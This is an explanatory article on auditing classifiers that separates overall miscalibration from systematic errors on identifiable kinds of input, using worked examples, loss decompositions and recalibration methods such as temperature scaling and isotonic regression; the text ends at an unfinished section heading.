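# Telling poor calibration from systematic error when auditing a classifier

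## Overconfident errors and their two explanations

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs into "cat" or "dog", or web pages into "hate speech" or "benign". Most classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled. Most also return a confidence with each prediction, which is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the prediction is right. In a neural network, the confidence usually comes from the last layer, which turns the raw outputs into one value per class so that the values add up to one. The class with the largest value is the prediction, and that value is its confidence.

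That arithmetic doesn't guarantee that the confidence matches how often the classifier is right. When the two do match, the classifier is calibrated. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hundred predictions, each made with 80% confidence, of which eighty should be correct. A calibrated classifier should therefore be wrong on a fifth of the predictions it makes at 80% and one in twenty of those it makes at 95%. Calibration differs from accuracy, since a program that guesses coin tosses with 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated even though its guesses are useless.

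The usual check on calibration is a reliability diagram. To draw one, an auditor takes predictions whose true labels are known, sorts them into bins by confidence (0.8 to 0.9, for example) and plots the share of correct predictions in each bin against the confidence there. For a calibrated classifier, the bars follow the diagonal. Bars below it show overconfidence, which means that confidence exceeds accuracy over a set of predictions. Guo and colleagues drew these diagrams for two networks tested on the same images. The bars of an old five-layer network lay close to the diagonal, while a 110-layer network was more accurate but far too confident. As they point out, the diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a wide gap may rest on a handful of cases.

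Counting the errors above a single confidence level is a rougher check. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) reports these counts for two text classifiers, Jev and Laya, on three datasets, using a confidence threshold of 0.8. A calibrated classifier should get no more than about 20% of these predictions wrong. Laya got 65 of 127 (51%) wrong on the first dataset, 39 of 145 (27%) on the second and 27 of 89 (30%) on the third. Jev got 13 of 169, 28 of 849 and 43 of 735 wrong, all below 10%. Jev could still be overconfident, because if most of its confidences were 0.99, an error rate of 3% would be three times too high.

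### Why auditors search for errors

An auditor often has to judge a classifier that somebody else built, without access to its training data. The auditor has a pool of unlabelled inputs and enough money to have a few hundred of them labelled. Labelling a random sample gives a fair estimate of overall accuracy, but it is a poor way to find errors that are both rare and confident.

In *Beat the Machine*, a 2011 workshop paper, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost calculate how many pages a person must read to find one that a hate speech filter missed. The filter is meant to keep advertisements off pages with hate speech, which make up fewer than one in a thousand web pages. Suppose it classifies 95% of the pages of each kind correctly. (The paper prints "95% error rate", but its arithmetic only works if 95% is the accuracy.) Among 20,000 random pages, about twenty contain hate speech, and the filter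 passes one of those as benign. A person has to read all 20,000 to find it, including about a thousand harmless pages that the filter flagged by mistake.

Sampling low-confidence predictions turns up errors much faster, but the low confidence already signaled that those predictions might be wrong. Attenberg and colleagues instead paid people to look for pages that the filter would get wrong. The hate-speech filter misclassified 27% of the pages they submitted, compared with 9% of the pages in a random sample spread evenly over the range of confidence. Across the hate-speech filter and a second one for adult content, a quarter of the errors people found were pages classified as benign with 100% confidence. Later researchers searched for errors using algorithms that choose which inputs a person should label.

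Attenberg and colleagues called these confident mistakes "unknown unknowns", after Donald Rumsfeld's remark, and much of the literature followed them. The phrase's meaning has since shifted. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) applies it to kinds of failure that testing has not yet found, whatever the system's confidence. "High-confidence error" is a less ambiguous term for a wrong prediction whose confidence lies above a chosen threshold.

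### Light cats and dark dogs

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard example of such an error. In a classifier's training photographs, every dog is black and every cat is white or brown. Colour separates the two classes perfectly, so the classifier may rely only on colour, not on noses or whiskers. If it does, it labels a white dog "cat" with high confidence.

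Lakkaraju and colleagues also built this case. From 25,000 pictures, they made a training half that contained only black dogs and cats that were not black. They then grouped the confident "cat" predictions on the remaining pictures by appearance and had a search algorithm draw from the groups. It drew often from a group of white chihuahuas and a group of brown dogs, which contained many errors, and less from a group of white cats, which contained few. The predictions in all three groups had passed the same confidence threshold.

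Suppose an auditor of such a classifier checks a hundred "cat" predictions made with 90% confidence and finds thirty errors instead of the expected ten. (The numbers are invented.) This could have happened in two ways.

The classifier's confidence may be too high everywhere, which is called miscalibration. If so, answers given with 90% confidence are right only 70% of the time for any sort of picture, light or dark, cat or dog, and the thirty errors have nothing in common. Guo and colleagues describe how training can cause this. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce the penalty that training minimises by raising its confidence in those correct answers. Its confidence on new inputs then rises too, without a matching rise in accuracy.

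The classifier may instead fail on light dogs. Suppose 22 of the hundred pictures show light dogs, the classifier labels them all as cats, and eight of its other 78 predictions are wrong. Eight in 78 is about one in ten, the error rate expected at 90% confidence. This is a systematic error, because the confidence is sound except on one identifiable kind of input, which the classifier always gets wrong.

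A reliability diagram looks the same in both cases, with 70% correct at a confidence of 90%, because each bar averages over everything in its bin. To tell the cases apart, an auditor has to look at which pictures were misclassified. Both explanations may apply, since a classifier can be overconfident in general and even more so on light dogs. On the first dataset, a collection of questions, Laya classified requests for a definition as requests for a description 49 times, which may point to a specific weakness of this sort. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* suggests that the abbreviated names of the two classes may be hard to tell apart, but nobody tested whether fuller names would help, and a classifier can make an error often without making it confidently.

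A single confident error cannot show whether a classifier is poorly calibrated or makes a systematic error. Suppose a search finds a white terrier that the classifier labelled a cat with 95% confidence. A calibrated classifier gets one in twenty such predictions wrong, so a pool with a thousand of them contains about fifty errors, and a search designed to find errors is almost certain to find one. The auditor could have found this terrier if the confidences were accurate, if they were too high everywhere, or if the classifier had a particular problem with light-coloured dogs. Overconfidence can only be measured over a set of predictions. The terrier's colour does give the auditor a reason to label more light-coloured dogs. If the classifier gets many more of those wrong than their confidences imply, the excess errors need an explanation.

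### Are expected errors worth finding?

Researchers have disagreed about what a search for high-confidence errors should reward. Lakkaraju and colleagues give one unit for every error above a confidence threshold of 0.65 and subtract the cost of labelling. Attenberg and colleagues paid up to 50 cents for a page misjudged with near certainty and less for one misjudged at 75% confidence. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, object to giving full credit for near-duplicates. They found that under the one-unit rule, the best policy for one set of photographs kept returning similar tabby cats near a cage. Their own scheme rewards a set of errors above the threshold according to how much of the pool resembles those errors. All three schemes give credit for errors that the classifier's stated confidence had already allowed for.

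The case for doing so rests on how people use confidence. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* describes a common arrangement in which a person checks whether a photograph shows a cat only when the system is unsure. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* starts from the same practice of using confidence to decide how far to trust a prediction. A confident error therefore passes to the next step unchecked. With the hate-speech filter, the firm may never learn of the error, because the system's ordinary operation doesn't reveal the true label.

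Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, reply that finding errors at the rate implied by a classifier's confidence does not show that anything is wrong. At a confidence of 0.65, a calibrated classifier errs on 35% of its predictions, so an auditor who labels a hundred of these and counts 35 errors has learned that the confidence is accurate. In the later conference version, they accept that the worry about unguarded predictions is well founded, but hold that users can and should plan for errors at the expected rate, though they cannot plan for a confidence that overstates the accuracy.

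They also report that, on four datasets, simply labelling the predictions closest to the threshold earned more of Bansal and Weld's coverage reward than the search Bansal and Weld had designed to earn it. Bansal and Weld had reported the opposite ranking on the same four datasets, so this result alone is inconclusive. Whichever ranking is right, errors are most common at low confidence, and a search can find many of them by staying there. Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, add that when errors turn up at the expected rate, random draws from the same range of confidence would have found about as many.

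Maurer and Bennette have the stronger argument for an auditor trying to find out what is wrong with a classifier, since only errors beyond the expected number need explaining. Their argument is less useful to someone harmed by the errors. A wrong diagnosis made with 95% confidence does the patient the same harm whether or not the hospital expected one in twenty to be wrong. But if one in twenty is too many, the problem is the hospital's rule for when a doctor must check a diagnosis, since even a perfectly calibrated classifier would be wrong that often at 95% confidence.

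Errors can follow a pattern even when their total matches the classifier's stated confidence. If a classifier makes a hundred "cat" predictions at 90% confidence and exactly ten are wrong, those ten could be the only light dogs in the set. The reliability diagram would show no fault, yet the classifier would have got every light dog wrong. The errors in *Beat the Machine* did show some pattern. Attenberg and colleagues could train a second model on them that separated the hateful pages from the benign ones fairly well, which would be difficult if the errors were unrelated. An auditor therefore has to compare the number of errors with the expected number within particular kinds of input as well as over the whole set.

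### What each finding calls for

If the confidence is too high everywhere, the remedy is recalibration, which replaces the confidence scores with corrected ones, using a map fitted on labelled data that were not used for training. In the invented case, a stated 90% becomes 70%, so a rule that sends every prediction below 80% to a person now catches these predictions. Maurer and Bennette note that an auditor may be able to recalibrate a classifier when retraining is not feasible, because estimating its overconfidence can take fewer labels than refitting it. Recalibration changes how much a user should trust the predicted classes, but not the classes themselves.

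Correcting the scores does little to fix the errors on light dogs. Lakkaraju and colleagues suggest handing the kind of input where the classifier fails to another procedure or a person, or retraining the classifier with the errors that the search discovered. Gathering new photographs of light dogs and dark cats would address the cause directly. Retraining on the errors alone is risky. Attenberg and colleagues warn that giving a model's biggest mistakes too much weight can be catastrophic for learning, much as a few outliers can pull a regression line away from the rest of the data.

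The wrong remedy wastes work and can leave the original problem in place. Suppose the problem is confined to the 22 light dogs, but the auditor lowers every 90% confidence to 70%. The other 78 predictions, which are right about nine times in ten, now go to a person unnecessarily. The light dogs are still labeled as cats with 70% confidence, though the classifier gets none of them right. In the opposite case, where confidence is too high everywhere, the auditor might pay for thousands of photographs of light dogs, which the classifier handled no worse than any other animal. Its predictions for the other animals could stay as overconfident as before.

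Before searching for confident errors, Bennette and colleagues recalibrated their classifiers on validation data (labelled data held out from training) to try to rule out poor calibration as the explanation. One classifier had been trained on pictures of cats and dogs that included no black cats. After recalibration, the search still found dogs misclassified as cats with high confidence, and these dogs generally had light fur or stood against a light background. This pattern fits a systematic error well, though a set of misclassified light dogs is weaker evidence than a comparison of error rates between light and dark dogs.

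## How miscalibration and systematic error differ

A recalibration map gives all pictures with the same original confidence the same new confidence, whether the animal is light or dark. It can therefore correct confidence on average, but it can't separate two kinds of picture that the classifier scores alike.

### Confidence and two kinds of accuracy

Let s be the confidence of a prediction. Accuracy at a confidence, c(s), is the share of predictions made with confidence s that are correct. Accuracy at an input, q(x), is the probability that the prediction is correct for inputs exactly like x. The bars of a reliability diagram estimate c(s). Nobody can observe q(x) directly, because a label shows only whether one prediction was right, and a pool rarely contains two identical inputs.

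The accuracy c(s) is the average of q(x) over all inputs with confidence s, and individual inputs can lie far from that average. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond Calibration*, describe a calibrated classifier that gives a group of people a 0.6 probability of cancer. Calibration requires that 60% of the group have cancer, but the group could combine a subgroup in which everyone has it with another in which only 20% do. People often mistake a calibrated score for an individual's true probability, and Perez-Lebel and colleagues trace part of the confusion to loose definitions in the literature. They also show that high accuracy doesn't rule out such errors, by constructing a calibrated classifier that picks the more likely class for every input but never gives the true probability. In medicine, *Criteria for evaluating risk prediction of multiple outcomes* makes the same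 distinction between the risk among people with given characteristics and the risk among people with a given prediction.

Miscalibration is a gap between s and c(s), while a systematic error is a gap between c(s) and q(x) on an identifiable kind of input.

### Splitting the squared error

Let z be 1 when a prediction is correct and 0 when it is wrong. The squared error of the confidence is then (s − z)², and its average over all predictions is the Brier score, which dates from a 1950 article on weather forecasts. To see where this error comes from, write the difference as a sum of three gaps:

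s − z = (s − c) + (c − q) + (q − z)

Squaring the right-hand side gives three squares and three cross-products, and the cross-products all average to zero. Among inputs that share a confidence, s − c is a constant, while c − q averages to zero because c is the average of q. That removes the product of the first two gaps. Among inputs exactly like x, the values of s, c and q are all fixed, while q − z averages to zero because q is the average of z. That removes the other two products. The average of (q − z)² at x is q(1 − q), the variance of a coin that lands heads with probability q. With E standing for the average over all predictions, this leaves

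E[(s − z)²] = E[(s − c)²] + E[(c − q)²] + E[q(1 − q)]

The first term is the calibration loss, which is zero only if confidence matches accuracy at every score. The second is the grouping loss, which comes from inputs that share a confidence but differ in accuracy. It equals the variance of q among inputs with the same confidence, averaged over the confidences. The third is the irreducible loss, which would remain even if the classifier output q(x) for every input.

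Kull and Flach (2015) proved a more general version in *Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification*. It covers any number of classes and every strictly proper scoring rule, meaning a penalty whose expected value is lowest only when the stated probabilities are the true ones. Their result is about the probability of each class, not the probability of being correct, but Perez-Lebel and colleagues note that it also holds for the confidence in the predicted class, since "correct" and "wrong" can be treated as the two classes.

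A small example from Kull and Flach shows how grouping loss arises. Eight items have two features each, and a model estimates the probability of one of two classes from the first feature alone. The true probability depends only on the second. The model gives four items a probability of 0.9, although the true value is 1 for two of them and 0.5 for the other two. It gives the remaining four 0.3, where the true value is 0.5. The Brier score is 0.5, the sum of 0.0625 calibration loss, 0.0625 grouping loss and 0.375 irreducible loss. Kull and Flach add the squared errors for both classes, as the original Brier score does, so their figures are twice what the formula above would give. The grouping loss arises because the model ignores the second feature.

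### A thousand predictions at 95%

Suppose a classifier makes 1,000 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.95. Its accuracy is 95% on 900 of them but only 50% on the other 100, which might be pictures of light-coloured animals. On average, the large group would contain 45 errors and the small group 50. That makes 95 errors in total, while a confidence of 0.95 implies only 50 across all 1,000 predictions.

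Since 905 of the 1,000 predictions are correct, recalibration replaces 0.95 with 0.905.

| Group | Predictions | Errors | Errors implied by 0.95 | Ratio | Errors implied by 0.905 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 900 | 45 | 45 | 1.0 | 85.5 | 0.53 |
| Small | 100 | 50 | 5 | 10 | 9.5 | 5.3 |
| Both | 1,000 | 95 | 50 | 1.9 | 95 | 1.0 |

The total number of errors now exactly matches what the classifier's confidence implies, but the small group still has 5.3 times as many errors as its confidence implies. The large group's confidence was right before and is now too low, since the group has only about half the errors implied.

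Before the correction, the calibration loss is (0.95 − 0.905)², or 0.0020. The grouping loss is 0.9 × (0.95 − 0.905)² + 0.1 × (0.5 − 0.905)², or 0.0182, nearly all of it from the small group. The irreducible loss is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.0678. The Brier score is the sum of the three, 0.0880. Resetting every confidence to 0.905 removes the calibration loss but doesn't change the other two terms, so the score falls only to 0.0860. Correct probabilities for both groups would have reduced the score ten times as much.

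A large grouping loss doesn't always indicate a severe systematic error, and a severe error can produce only a small loss. Suppose a classifier has the same confidence on 10,000 inputs, but is right on 95% of 9,990 of them and always wrong on the other ten. The grouping loss is about 0.0009, a twentieth of the figure above. It is small because it is an average over all the inputs and the affected kind is rare, but anyone who depends on those ten predictions still gets a wrong answer.

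### What a correction to the score leaves alone

A strictly increasing recalibration map always gives a higher confidence a higher corrected value, so the ranking of the predictions stays the same. A person who checks the two hundred least confident predictions will see the same two hundred before and after recalibration, and will still miss a light dog near the top of the ranking. Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel (2020), in *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification*, add that applying an increasing function to each of a classifier's class scores leaves its accuracy unchanged.

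The grouping loss also stays the same. A strictly increasing map gives two inputs equal corrected confidences exactly when their original confidences were equal, so it moves no input from one group to another, and c stays the same for every input. The value of q doesn't depend on the scores. The average of (c − q)² therefore can't change, and only the gap between s and c can close. Kull and Flach compare their model with a second one that gives the last four items 0.4 instead of 0.3. The calibration loss falls from 0.0625 to 0.0325, but the grouping loss is the same because both models give the same items equal scores.

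A map that merges scores can increase the grouping loss. For example, if 500 predictions at 0.8 and 500 at 0.9 are all exactly as accurate as stated, giving them all a confidence of 0.85 keeps the average confidence correct but raises the grouping loss from 0 to 0.0025. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that, for squared error, merging always adds the variance of c (the actual accuracy at each score) among the merged scores. A correction based on the score alone therefore cannot reduce the grouping loss, since it either keeps the groups or merges some of them.

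Each bin of a reliability diagram also combines predictions with different confidence scores. An auditor who compares light and dark animals within a wide bin may find that the classifier makes more errors on the light ones only because it gave them lower confidence scores.

### The miscalibration field

*Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) proposes a miscalibration field, δ(x), which keeps the differences between inputs that a reliability diagram averages away. It is the true probability of the outcome at input x minus the classifier's score there. When the outcome is a correct prediction, δ(x) = q(x) − s(x), where q(x) is the probability that the prediction is correct and s(x) is the score. The classifier is overconfident on inputs like x if δ(x) is negative and underconfident if it is positive.

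In the invented example, the field is 0 for the large group and −0.45 for the small one. Its average is −0.045, the gap the reliability diagram shows. Recalibration changes the field to +0.045 for the large group and −0.405 for the small one, which brings the average to zero.

The field δ contains both kinds of fault, because it equals (c − s) + (q − c). The cross-product averages to zero as before, so the average of δ² is the calibration loss plus the grouping loss. Kull and Flach call this sum the epistemic loss, the extra loss a classifier incurs because its probabilities aren't the best possible. Recalibration can remove c − s, but removing q − c requires information about the input.

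A classifier can have large systematic errors even when it looks calibrated from the start. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar generated 10,000 artificial data points in three clusters. The classifier's scores were correct in one cluster. The true log-odds (the logarithm of the probability of an outcome divided by the probability of its absence) were one unit higher than the classifier's in another cluster and one unit lower in the third. At a score of 0.8, the true probabilities are therefore about 0.80, 0.92 and 0.60. If the clusters are equally common at that score, the average is 0.77, close enough to 0.8 that few auditors would worry. The classifier looked nearly calibrated on the reliability diagram for the whole set, but separate diagrams for the clusters showed large errors in opposite directions. The true errors were known because the data were artificial, so this check isn't possible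 with real data.

### Is a systematic error just miscalibration on a subgroup?

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar use the word "miscalibration" for a failure on one kind of input. One could argue that this usage is right and that the distinction between miscalibration and systematic error is false. If a classifier's confidence stays at 0.95 on light-coloured animals while its accuracy falls to 50%, its confidence is wrong for those animals. A reliability diagram for those 100 pictures alone would show a gap of 45 percentage points. On this view, a systematic error is miscalibration that the auditor has averaged over too large a set.

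Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) formally defined the idea in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, out of concern for fairness. A lender's algorithm might assign everyone in a poor community the same low probability of repaying a loan. This could be calibrated for the community as a whole and still penalise the members who would repay. They call a predictor α-calibrated on a set of people if, after setting aside at most a fraction α of the set, the average true probability among the members who received each predicted value v is within α of v. A predictor is α-multicalibrated on a collection of sets if it is α-calibrated on all of them. The sets may overlap, and they needn't correspond to legally protected groups.

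Their simplest case is a population where the outcome is certain for half the members and impossible for the rest. A predictor that says 0.5 for everyone is perfectly calibrated on the whole population, and its entire loss is grouping loss. If the predictor must also be calibrated on the half for whom the outcome is certain, it must give those members a value near 1. In the 1,000 predictions, requiring calibration on the light-coloured animals lowers their confidence to about 0.5 and allows the others to return to 0.95. The Brier score then falls to 0.0678, which no function of the original confidence alone could achieve.

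The objection is correct up to a point, but taken to its limit it makes every error a case of miscalibration. An auditor could always collect the 95 wrong predictions afterwards and find that the classifier's accuracy on that set is zero. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues consider a set whose members did better than predicted. The learning algorithm may have missed something in the data, or the members may have been lucky. They require calibration on all sets that an efficient computation could have identified from the available data, and only on those. Calibration on every possible set would require essentially perfect predictions, which a small sample of labels can't support.

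They illustrate the problem with rain forecasts for two cities over ten days. In one city, the forecast is an 80% chance of rain every day, and it rains on eight days. In the other, the forecast is 20% every day, and it rains on two. Both sets of forecasts are perfectly calibrated, yet the mayor of the rainier city might complain that its sunny days were forecast far more pessimistically than the other city's. The complaint fails because nobody could have told the sunny days from the rainy ones in advance.

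An audit of the cat-and-dog classifier can go wrong in the same way. Predicting "cat" for a dog is an error by definition, so the set "dogs among the cat predictions" has an accuracy of zero for every classifier. An auditor has to define the set by something visible without the true label, such as a light coat or a long muzzle, and count all its members, including the cats. Lakkaraju and colleagues' grouping by appearance meets this condition, even though people later described one group as white chihuahuas.

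In Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' main result, the number of labelled examples sufficient to learn a multicalibrated predictor grows only with the logarithm of the number of sets, so adding more sets increases it little. But halving the tolerance α multiplies this bound by about 45, and halving the size of the smallest set multiplies it by almost three. These are upper bounds, and a particular problem may need far fewer labels, but they suggest why rare kinds of input are the hardest to protect.

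### From mean to strong calibration

Medical statisticians reached a similar position from the other direction, by asking how much calibration a doctor needs. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues, in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*, distinguish four levels:

- Mean calibration requires the average predicted risk to equal the overall rate of the event.
- Weak calibration also requires that the predictions are, on the whole, neither too extreme nor too moderate. A logistic curve fitted to the outcomes must have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1.
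- Moderate calibration is calibration in the ordinary sense, or c(s) = s.
- Strong calibration requires the predicted risk to be right for every combination of patient characteristics in the model, or q(x) = s(x).

Matching the total number of errors establishes only mean calibration. In Kull and Flach's eight-item example, adding 0.025 to every score makes the average exactly right but hardly changes the loss, because one of the model's two scores was too high and the other too low. When all 1,000 predictions have the same confidence, mean and moderate calibration are equivalent, so correcting the total achieves both. Neither kind of calibration gives the small group a correct confidence.

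Van Calster and colleagues also built a case in which a model passes the moderate test but fails the strong one. They simulated patients with four characteristics, each with three possible values, which gives 81 combinations. They tested a model that overstated the effects of two characteristics and understated those of the other two. Its calibration curve followed the diagonal, but the event rates for individual combinations were scattered on both sides of it.

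That test used ten million simulated patients. With a hundred patients, many combinations contained a single person, whose observed event rate could only be 0% or 100%. Even with 10,000 patients to develop a correctly specified model and 10,000 to test it, some combinations still fell off the diagonal. In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) therefore describe strong calibration as utopian and advise against aiming for it.

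Van Calster and colleagues prefer moderate calibration as a target. They prove that decisions based on a moderately calibrated model do at least as well, on average, as treating everyone or no one. They measure this by net benefit, which adds up correct decisions to treat and subtracts mistaken ones, weighted by how much worse a mistake is. The guarantee is weak, as the 1,000 predictions show. Suppose a firm accepts a prediction without a human check only if it is at least 90% likely to be correct. One accepted error then cancels the gain from nine accepted correct predictions. With every confidence at 0.905, the firm accepts all 1,000 predictions and gains 905 − 9 × 95, or 50 units, which is better than accepting none. If it could send the small group to a person, it would gain 855 − 9 × 45, or 450 units, before paying for the checks. Van Calster and colleagues found a smaller difference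 of the same kind in their own simulation, where the true model gave more net benefit than a moderately calibrated one.

### What information may the correction use?

The distinction between miscalibration and systematic error holds despite the objection, but it depends on which information a correction may use. A correction based only on the confidence can close the gap between s and c(s), but it cannot correct for the excess errors on light-coloured animals. If it may also use coat colour, it can lower the confidence for those animals alone, and the same errors then count as miscalibration. An auditor should therefore state which information the recalibration used before calling the remaining excess a systematic error.

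At the extreme, a correction could use the whole input. A clear photograph usually shows whether the animal is a dog, so for inputs exactly like that photograph the prediction is either always right or always wrong. Every q(x) is then 0 or 1, the irreducible loss is zero, and each ordinary mistake adds to the grouping loss. The calculation with 1,000 predictions avoided this by assuming that nothing was known about a picture except whether it belonged to the large or small group. Van Calster and colleagues similarly note that calibration is always relative to the patient characteristics in the model, and that patients who match on all of them may still differ on one that the model leaves out. A grouping loss above zero is therefore weak evidence of a systematic error, and the auditor also needs a description that identifies the inputs where the errors occur.

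Distinguishing miscalibration from systematic error is useful in practice because an auditor can correct the score without knowing anything about coats or muzzles, but has to find a subgroup before correcting its errors.

Suppose instead that the classifier had given the 100 pictures of light-coloured animals a confidence of 0.5. It would have made the same 50 errors, but that is the number its confidence implied. The miscalibration field would be zero everywhere, and so would the calibration and grouping losses. Someone might still want a classifier that handles light-coloured animals better, but an auditor who trusted this one's confidence would not be misled. An auditor comparing error rates between light and dark animals therefore also needs to look at the classifier's confidence on each group.

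## Recalibrating on validation data

To test whether poor calibration explains an excess of errors, the auditor fits a recalibration map on validation data and applies it to every prediction in the audited pool (the unlabelled data under examination). The auditor then calculates how many errors the corrected confidences imply. If a search finds more errors than that, scores that are too high everywhere can't explain the extra ones. Bennette and colleagues say the aim is to ensure that the errors are systematic and "not an artifact of poor model calibration".

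This is an argument by elimination, so it depends on how well the map fits. Any miscalibration that the map leaves in place will look like a systematic error. A matching total doesn't rule out a systematic error either, because the corrected confidence already reflects errors on any light-coloured animals in the validation data. The excess then appears only if light-coloured animals make up a larger share of the auditor's search than of the validation data.

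### Temperature scaling

Bennette and colleagues used temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues had recommended for neural networks in 2017. It divides the network's raw outputs (one per class, called logits) by the same positive number T before the last layer turns them into probabilities. With logits v₁ to v_K, the corrected confidence is the largest of the values

exp(v_k / T) / Σ_j exp(v_j / T)

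A T above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, a T below 1 spreads them apart, and T = 1 changes nothing. The order of the classes stays the same, so the predictions don't change. An auditor who can see the class probabilities but not the logits can raise each probability to the power 1/T and rescale the results to add up to one. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that this gives the same probabilities as dividing the logits by T.

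To fit T, the auditor minimises the average penalty on the n validation items,

L(T) = −(1/n) Σ log p_T(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where p_T(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the corrected probability of the true label. With two classes, an error made at 99% confidence costs 4.6 and one made at 60% costs 0.9, so confident errors have a large influence on T. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives 0.5 to 3.0 as the typical range for T, so a value far outside it is a reason to check the data.

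With two classes, dividing the logits by T divides the log-odds of the confidence by T. Of the 1,000 predictions at 0.95, 905 were correct, so the penalty on them is lowest when the corrected confidence is 0.905. The log-odds are 2.944 for 0.95 and 2.254 for 0.905, so T = 2.944 / 2.254 = 1.306.

The same T lowers a confidence of 0.99 to 0.971, which nearly triples the implied error rate, from 1% to 2.9%. At 0.95, the implied error rate rises only from 5% to 9.5%. Three errors among a hundred predictions at 0.99 would exceed the expected number before the correction but about match it afterward. However, no validation item had a confidence of 0.99, so the near-tripling comes entirely from the formula.

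With more than two classes, the correction also depends on the probabilities of the other classes. At T = 2, a confidence of 0.6 becomes 0.55 if one other class has the remaining 0.4, but 0.38 if four other classes have 0.1 each.

### What a single temperature leaves uncorrected

Fitting a single number can satisfy only one condition. With two classes, the penalty is lowest when the gaps between outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong) and corrected confidence, each weighted by the log-odds of the original confidence, add up to zero. These weighted gaps only have to cancel over the whole validation set, so the gaps can still be large in one part of it.

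Suppose that 500 validation predictions have a confidence of 0.80 and are right 80% of the time, while another 500 have a confidence of 0.99 and are right 95% of the time. Only the second group is overconfident. The best single temperature is about 1.34, which changes 0.80 to 0.738 and 0.99 to 0.969.

| Original confidence | Predictions | Errors | Implied by original confidence | Implied after temperature scaling | Implied by a separate correction for each score |
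|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 500 | 100 | 100 | 131 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 500 | 25 | 5 | 16 | 25 |
| Both | 1,000 | 125 | 105 | 147 | 125 |

The temperature corrects too much at 0.80 and too little at 0.99. An auditor who searched only above 0.9 would find 1.6 times as many errors as the corrected confidence implies and might call the excess a systematic error, although a better correction of the score would remove it. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) describes another way to choose T, by setting the average confidence equal to the accuracy. That would bring the implied total to 125 errors, but only 9 of them would be at 0.99, so the ratio of actual to implied errors there would rise to 2.7.

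Miscalibration can also differ between predicted classes. Suppose a classifier predicts "cat" half the time and "dog" half the time, always with a confidence of 0.95. The "cat" predictions are right 91% of the time and the "dog" predictions 99%. Overall accuracy is 95%, so the best temperature is 1 and temperature scaling changes nothing. An auditor who labels 500 "cat" predictions will find about 45 errors instead of the expected 25, even if the errors have nothing in common beyond the predicted class.

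This matters for Bennette and colleagues' audit because they searched a single class of predictions for each classifier, such as "cat", but describe no separate temperature for that class. They do give reliability diagrams for the searched classes. After scaling, the cats-and-dogs classifier showed very little overconfidence on its "cat" predictions, so a fault of this kind is unlikely to explain the light-coloured dogs they found among those predictions.

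### Maps with more freedom

Platt scaling, which dates from 1999, can correct a difference between two classes. It fits a logistic curve to the validation data,

corrected probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·v + b)))

where v is the log-odds of one class, say "dog". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes temperature scaling as the special case with b = 0. A positive b shifts every prediction towards "dog". In the example, a = 1.17 and b = 1.14 give exactly the right confidence for both classes.

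The shift also turns any "cat" prediction made with less than about 73% confidence into "dog". Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only correction linear in the logits that never changes a prediction. An auditor who wants to examine the classifier as people use it should keep the original prediction and use the corrected probability of that class as its confidence. Platt scaling also assumes a particular curve. Wenger and colleagues note that this curve is justified if the scores within each class follow normal distributions with equal variance, which an auditor can check roughly by plotting the scores.

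Vector scaling extends the idea to many classes by giving each one its own multiplier and shift. Guo and colleagues compared these maps by expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins of a reliability diagram, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. For their 110-layer network on images from a hundred classes, vector scaling and a single temperature each reduced the error from 16.5% to 1.3%. The fitted multipliers were nearly equal, so these networks had little class-specific miscalibration. This is only partly reassuring for an audit, because they had not removed a group such as black cats from the training data.

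Guo and colleagues also tried matrix scaling, in which every corrected logit depends on all the original ones. With a hundred classes, it has 10,100 parameters, which they fitted on 5,000 validation images. The calibration error rose to 25.5%.

Isotonic regression assumes only that accuracy doesn't fall as confidence rises, not that it follows a particular curve. It fits the non-decreasing step function that comes closest to the validation outcomes in squared error. If accuracy is 70%, 78% and 74% at three rising scores with equal numbers of predictions, it keeps the 70% and pools the other two at 76%. It can correct a fault confined to one score range, and it would produce the last column of the table.

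The drawback of isotonic regression is that each step depends only on the validation items within it. In Guo and colleagues' tests on photographs of 196 kinds of car, with 4,020 validation images, isotonic regression left the calibration error at 4.3%, while temperature scaling reduced it to 2.4%. On film reviews with two classes, isotonic regression did slightly better (1.7% against 1.8%).

Both methods can fail when errors are scarce. If the top step contains no errors, isotonic regression raises the confidence there to 100%. The corrected scores then predict no errors, so a single mistake in the audited pool looks like proof of a fault. Temperature scaling fails in the same way if the whole validation set contains no errors. Mattei and Loureiro show that the penalty then keeps falling as T approaches zero, which pushes every confidence towards 100%. They suggest keeping T at or above 1,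 or smoothing the labels slightly.

For an audit of "cat" predictions, a simple compromise is to fit one temperature to the validation items that the classifier labelled "cat". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* suggests separate temperatures when overconfidence varies by class or kind of input, but warns that they need more validation data and can overfit.

### How few labels inform the top of the scale

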